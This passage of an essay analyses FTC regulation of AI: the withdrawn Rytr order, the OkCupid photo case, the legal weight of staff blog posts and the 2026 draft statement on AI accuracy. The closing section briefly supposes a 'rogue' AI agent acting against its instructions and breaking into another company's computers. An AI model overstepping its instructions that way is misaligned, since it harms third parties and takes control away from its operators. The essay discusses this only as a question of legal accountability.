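Melissa Holyoak argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the injury alleged in the unfairness charge was speculative, because the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. A draft saves time, and even an irrelevant detail can be useful. For example, a draft about dog shampoo that mentions shedding might remind a customer that the dog has been shedding more. She objected to using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies may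 change their behavior in response.

The dissenters' case against the ban was stronger than their case against the evidence. Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC did not have to wait for a fake review to appear. Holyoak acknowledged that some of the heaviest users' drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. But the order took the tool away from everyone, including people who wanted help with one honest review. A limit on drafts per customer, or a duty to investigate accounts with thousands of them, would have fitted the evidence better. Either might also have satisfied Ferguson's test, since a company with records of 10,000 reviews in one account arguably has reason to know what they are for.

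Ferguson's view became the commission's on 22 December 2025, when it set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. The vote was 2–0, according to the FTC. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* follows the two dissents closely. It concludes that the original complaint described no violation, and that an order without a violation protects nobody and unduly burdens AI innovation. The commissioners responded to the point about heavy users by saying that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew anyone was using the reviews to break the law, or even that anyone had published them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the decision the first FTC action to implement the White House's AI Action Plan.

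The commissioners treated the burden on innovation as a consequence of the legal error. They did not claim that they could cancel a sound order just because it was expensive for an AI company. Their reasoning also does not undermine the Rite Aid theory, because Rite Aid ran its system itself and the FTC had alleged real injuries.

### Deletion and unfairness under Ferguson

Under Ferguson, the FTC's closest parallel to Everalbum is its case against the dating app OkCupid. In March 2026 the FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) identifies it as Clarifai, an AI company that received the photos in 2014 to train face recognition models.

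The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but requires no payment or deletion. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) calls it the first privacy action under Section 5 since Ferguson became chairman, and notes that it also doesn't require a compliance program.

Clarifai deleted the photos and the models anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, although nobody had accused it of wrongdoing. By then it had held the photos for about twelve years. A settlement with OkCupid could not by itself have made Clarifai delete its models, but the FTC could have required OkCupid to request the deletion, as it had required Rite Aid to direct third parties to delete theirs.

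On the day of the settlement, Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, told a conference that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures" but that "all options are definitely on the table". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report his remarks and note that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion either.

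The commission still orders companies to delete data. In 2025 Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, agreed to delete personal information it had collected without parents' consent and to confirm this under oath. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) does not require Apitor to delete models or algorithms, unlike the Kurbo order. But the charges concerned children's location data and not the training of models, so this difference is weak evidence that the commission has become reluctant to order algorithm deletion. The OkCupid case is better evidence, because Clarifai had trained models on the photos.

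Officials are now also more skeptical that privacy promises are material to consumers. Fair had told companies that their face recognition practices might be "highly material" to consumers. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (March 2026), Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called privacy "often a secondary characteristic" of a product and said that claims about it may be less likely to be material. He thanked Jillson, among others, for her help with the remarks. The OkCupid case shows that the commission will still act on a broken privacy promise, though with a much lighter remedy.

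The Ferguson commission still uses unfairness as a legal theory. Mufarrige cited two unfairness counts in a February 2026 case against Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. But he spoke mainly of deception when he discussed AI. The recent cases that the lawyer DiResta (2026) describes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* concern false claims about products, consent or income. In none of them did the FTC accuse a company of unfairly using biased or inaccurate AI on people, as it had accused Rite Aid of doing.

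The commission's proposed policy statement of July 2026 likewise treats inaccuracy as a question of deception. As DiResta explains, wrong answers do not necessarily violate Section 5, but a company may deceive its users if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. This approach would not have helped the shoppers whom Rite Aid's employees accused of theft. They had not bought an AI product or relied on any claim about one, so only Section 5's ban on unfair practices protected them.

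## How lawyers used the posts and how FTC guidance changed after 2024

A company can learn how the FTC reads Section 5 from one of Fair's posts, from the Rite Aid order or from the policy statement that the commission proposed in July 2026. These carry very different legal force. From strongest to weakest, the sources of FTC law are:

| Source | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
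| Statute | Congress | Every business within its scope | Section 5 |
| Rule | The commission, using powers Congress gave it | Every business within its scope | The Business Opportunity Rule |
| Litigated decision | A court, or the commission after a contested case | The parties, with weight as precedent in later cases | The 1977 Listerine ruling |
| Consent order | The commission and a company, by agreement | The company and any people the order names | The Rite Aid order |
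| Policy statement | The commissioners, by vote | Nobody outside the agency | The 1983 statement on deception |
| Staff guidance | FTC employees | Nobody | Fair's posts |

That ordering is a little too simple, because a court can strike down a rule if the FTC had no power to make it. Judges also decide for themselves what Section 5 means. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF stress this in their *Comments* (2026), citing a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that an unclear statute does not by itself give an agency the power to decide what it means. A policy statement can persuade a judge if its reasoning is good, but it cannot create a duty. The FTC wrote in its policy statement on disparate impact (harm that falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it) that the statement does not "operate to bind the FTC or the public".

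BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Staff posts rank lower still, because the commissioners don't vote on them. Some policy statements become important over time. The commission attached its 1983 statement on deception to a decision in a contested case, and it still uses the statement's test.

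Fair's posts belong at the bottom of the table, but much of what she wrote in them restates law from higher up. For example, her Automators post told readers to check whether the Business Opportunity Rule covered them, and that rule bound any business it covered, regardless of her post. The Everalbum settlement order, however, bound only Everalbum, so the lessons she drew from it for other companies were informed predictions of what the FTC would object to next. A careful lawyer would trace each lesson to its source before relying on it.

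The dispute over what a post can establish reached Congress when Khan was asked about Michael Atleson's "Keep your AI claims in check". The concern is that companies may treat such posts as lists of new duties, although no commissioner has voted on them and no court has reviewed them. But Atleson's post mainly restated the long-standing requirement that advertisers substantiate their claims. An advertiser would not break the law merely by failing to answer one of his questions. The FTC would still have to show deception under Section 5, and ignoring the post would not by itself expose a company to civil penalties. The post mainly makes it harder for an advertiser to claim surprise.

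### How lawyers used Fair's work

Lawyers treated Fair's posts as a quick and reliable way to learn what a new case meant for their clients. Frankfurt Kurnit based a client alert on her Automators post. Others, including New York University, a textile trade magazine and a privacy blog, reprinted her work.

The outline of FTC precedent that Fair handed out at conferences was more useful for legal research than her posts, because it covered court rulings as well as settlements. The law firm BakerHostetler has since continued the outline. A private firm could do this without weakening it, because the outline's authority had always come from the cases Fair listed.

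Law firms used posts by Fair's colleagues mostly to predict what the FTC would do next, as Wiley did with Elisa Jillson's 2021 post on biased algorithms. Such predictions can become outdated. In its statement on disparate impact, the FTC now condemns liability for unintended bias as harmful to the public. Fair's accounts of what Everalbum and Rite Aid allegedly did have held up better because the complaints she described did not change when the agency's leadership did.

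### The posts the FTC removed in 2025

In March 2025 WIRED reported that the FTC had taken down four years of business guidance posts, including some on AI and on privacy cases against Amazon and Microsoft. Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites* quotes that report and calls the removal potentially illegal.

WIRED's *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI* (2025), published that October, named three more posts from Khan's tenure:

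- **"On Open-Weights Foundation Models"** (July 2024) discussed AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. From 1 September 2025 its address led to the landing page of the FTC's Office of Technology.
- **"Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI"** (October 2023), by two FTC technologists, began redirecting to the same page in late August.
- **"AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm"** (3 January 2025) disappeared from its address, which, according to Raw Story, displayed an error message.

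The FTC gave no reason for deleting the posts, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* describes the deletions as part of a gradual removal of Khan's positions from the agency. That is plausible, but the FTC deleted more than warnings about AI. It also removed the open-weights post, which supported making models widely available.

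Fair wrote none of the three posts. The March removal is more likely to have affected her work, since she wrote about Automators, Rite Aid and NGL during those four years. Her Everalbum post dates from January 2021, just before that period. WIRED described the March removals by period and subject, so its report doesn't establish what happened to each of her posts. The NGL post still appears on the FTC's search site, so at least one survives in some form. A post missing from a listing page could also still open at its own address.

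Deleting a post does not change the law, so the Rite Aid order still binds the company. The deletions mainly hurt small businesses without a lawyer, which are the most likely to depend on a free explanation in plain English.

### The 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

The most important new guidance under Ferguson began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order required the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to the models' "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026 the commission announced a draft, having voted 2–0 to seek comments on it. The official version, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was published on 7 July.

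The commission's theory of deception has five steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. The FTC quotes their marketing, including xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Reasonable customers therefore expect the system to try to be accurate, and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim.
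3. A developer deliberately makes the system put another aim ahead of accuracy. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to alter factual answers in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".
4. The difference is material, because it affects whether people use the system or rely on its answers.
5. The company does not disclose the other aim clearly enough to change what customers expect, so it has deceived them.

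Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC's draft statement is aimed at deliberate steering, not at errors that come from a model's technical limits. A developer may also choose aims other than accuracy if it tells users. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a line in the terms of service is not enough, and the more surprising the aim, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

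The FTC presents all this as ordinary deception law. Its starting point is reasonable, since users can rarely tell from an answer that someone has biased it. If a company advertised a chatbot as finding the cheapest flights and secretly made it favor a partner airline, almost everyone would call that deceptive. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, accepted the broader concern in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), which treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue.

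The first two steps are the weakest. Fair's case posts began with the words one company had shown its customers, whereas the commission attributes a single promise to a whole industry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the commission cites no survey, study or complaint data in the draft to show what consumers expect, even though it reminds companies that they must substantiate their own claims. They also note that the marketing quoted in the draft varies. Anthropic advertised its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", while xAI promised "unfiltered answers". In an actual case, the FTC could fix much of this weakness by relying on the defendant's own advertisements.

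Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reads the legal analysis in the FTC's draft statement as covering only what companies claim about their models, without making a model's own statements unlawful. On this reading, the draft's political language suggests something bolder, but its argument supports only "the anodyne proposition" that a company may not lie about its chatbot. If the commission enforced the statement that way, the statement would add little to the Workado case.

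### Can the FTC police accuracy without policing opinions?

Most critics feared the bolder reading, and they came from both left and right. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected to the government making itself "the arbiter of truth". The free-market Washington Legal Foundation agreed. In its *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), its lawyer Zac Morgan said the agency could not act as "the Federal Truth Commission".

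*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission from a technology policy think tank, argues mainly from the First Amendment, which gives the government more room to regulate advertising than other speech. It accepts that a chatbot recommending products because of a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. But it argues that most chatbot answers are not advertising, and that the FTC cannot check a promise of objectivity without judging the answers themselves. In 2004 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, refused for this reason to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. Encyclopedias also promised accuracy and impartiality for a century, and the FTC pursued their publishers over sales tactics, not the content of the articles.

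This argument is strong for political questions but goes too far if it covers every promise of accuracy. The FTC could test Workado's accuracy claim for its AI-text detector because each text in a test has a known author, human or machine. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF treat that case as a proper use of Section 5. Szóka and colleagues also allow for objectively disprovable claims, at least where health is involved. Accuracy claims are harder to judge when there is no known correct answer to test them against. The commission concedes in a footnote that the line between bias and neutrality "may be difficult to draw".

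The three digital-rights groups also object that the FTC has no neutral version of a finished language model to compare it with. A model first learns patterns from a huge amount of text. Then, in a stage called post-training, developers teach it how to answer people by choosing which answers to reward. The commission could reply that it needs only a gap between what a company promised and what it deliberately did. That works for a specific promise, such as never favoring a political party, but not for a vague promise to give the "best output".

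The groups argue that a company disclosing bias would have to declare that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which would force it to endorse the government's description of its values. They prefer factual disclosures, such as publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a user types anything. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. Publishing the prompt is a better remedy than requiring a company to declare bias, though it would not reveal aims that a developer had built in through training.

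The groups also doubt that the commission would enforce the policy evenly. After one update, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The groups said in July 2026 that the FTC had taken no action against xAI over this or similar episodes. If someone at xAI deliberately steered those answers, the case would fit the FTC's five steps unusually well, since the company advertised Grok as truth-seeking. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that FTC commissioners are likely to follow the president's priorities more closely after a Supreme Court decision on his power to remove them.

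### State AI laws

The draft also targets the states, especially Colorado, whose revised AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. Developers can share liability for unlawful discrimination in uses they intended or marketed.

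The FTC worries that a developer facing such liability will alter accurate outputs to reduce differences between groups. The commission argues that obeying Colorado's law is no defense to a deception charge if the developer doesn't tell users about the changes. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported this position as a warning to companies that "alter or steer" outputs. The commission also argues that Section 5 overrides a state law to the extent that they conflict, a doctrine called implied preemption.

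The FTC's approach to disclosure undercuts this argument. If a clear notice prevents deception, a developer can adjust its model for Colorado, tell users it has done so, and obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might reply that state laws still obstruct federal policy because they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That conflict is less direct, and Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, not a detailed federal scheme for designing AI. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, rejects the claim that complying with state AI laws may violate Section 5.

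A policy statement could not settle whether Section 5 displaces state laws. The digital-rights groups compare it to a 2005 policy statement on internet access by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which later tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to a duty that Congress had given it. The FTC is better placed to sue a company because it can rely on Section 5, but it would still have to convince a court that the section displaces a particular state law.

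Some critics of the speech policy share the FTC's dislike of state regulation. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, agree that more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, threaten companies with a patchwork of rules, and they want Congress to write a national law instead. They also distinguish a state forcing a developer to adopt an ideology from a developer choosing one, which they consider free speech. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* also raises concerns about state laws but urges the FTC to use Section 5 with restraint.

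The comment period closed on 31 July. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry, *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), still lists the proposal as in consultation, with the FTC processing the responses. The proposal remains a draft until the commissioners adopt a final version, and even that version would not be binding.

### Ferguson's warning about "rogue" AI

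In September 2026 Ferguson addressed AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Bolt (2026) reported on 28 September that Ferguson would hold the people behind such systems accountable, not the tools, in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, an article on the conservative site Townhall. This is close to Khan's "no AI exemption", since a company could not escape responsibility by blaming its software. The warning does not bind the commission because it comes from one official.

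Two days later CNBC reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers and safety. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) reported that the agency was preparing to request documents and executives' testimony. On 4 October, Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* described the investigation as industry-wide and the requests as still to come. An investigation does not mean the FTC has found a violation.

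In *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan compared Ferguson's new stance with his dissent in the Rytr case. The two positions are compatible, because Ferguson had objected to blaming Rytr for what its customers might do with a writing tool, whereas when an agent acts against its instructions, there may be nobody to blame except the people who built or ran it.

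Section 5 would still limit a case over a rogue agent. If a company had promised customers that its agent would stay within set limits, the FTC could charge deception. Without such a promise, the FTC would have to prove unfairness. It would need to show substantial injury to consumers and, probably, that the company lacked safeguards, as it alleged against Rite Aid. An agent that broke into another company's computers might cause serious damage without substantially injuring consumers, unless the break-in also exposed customers' data or cost them money.
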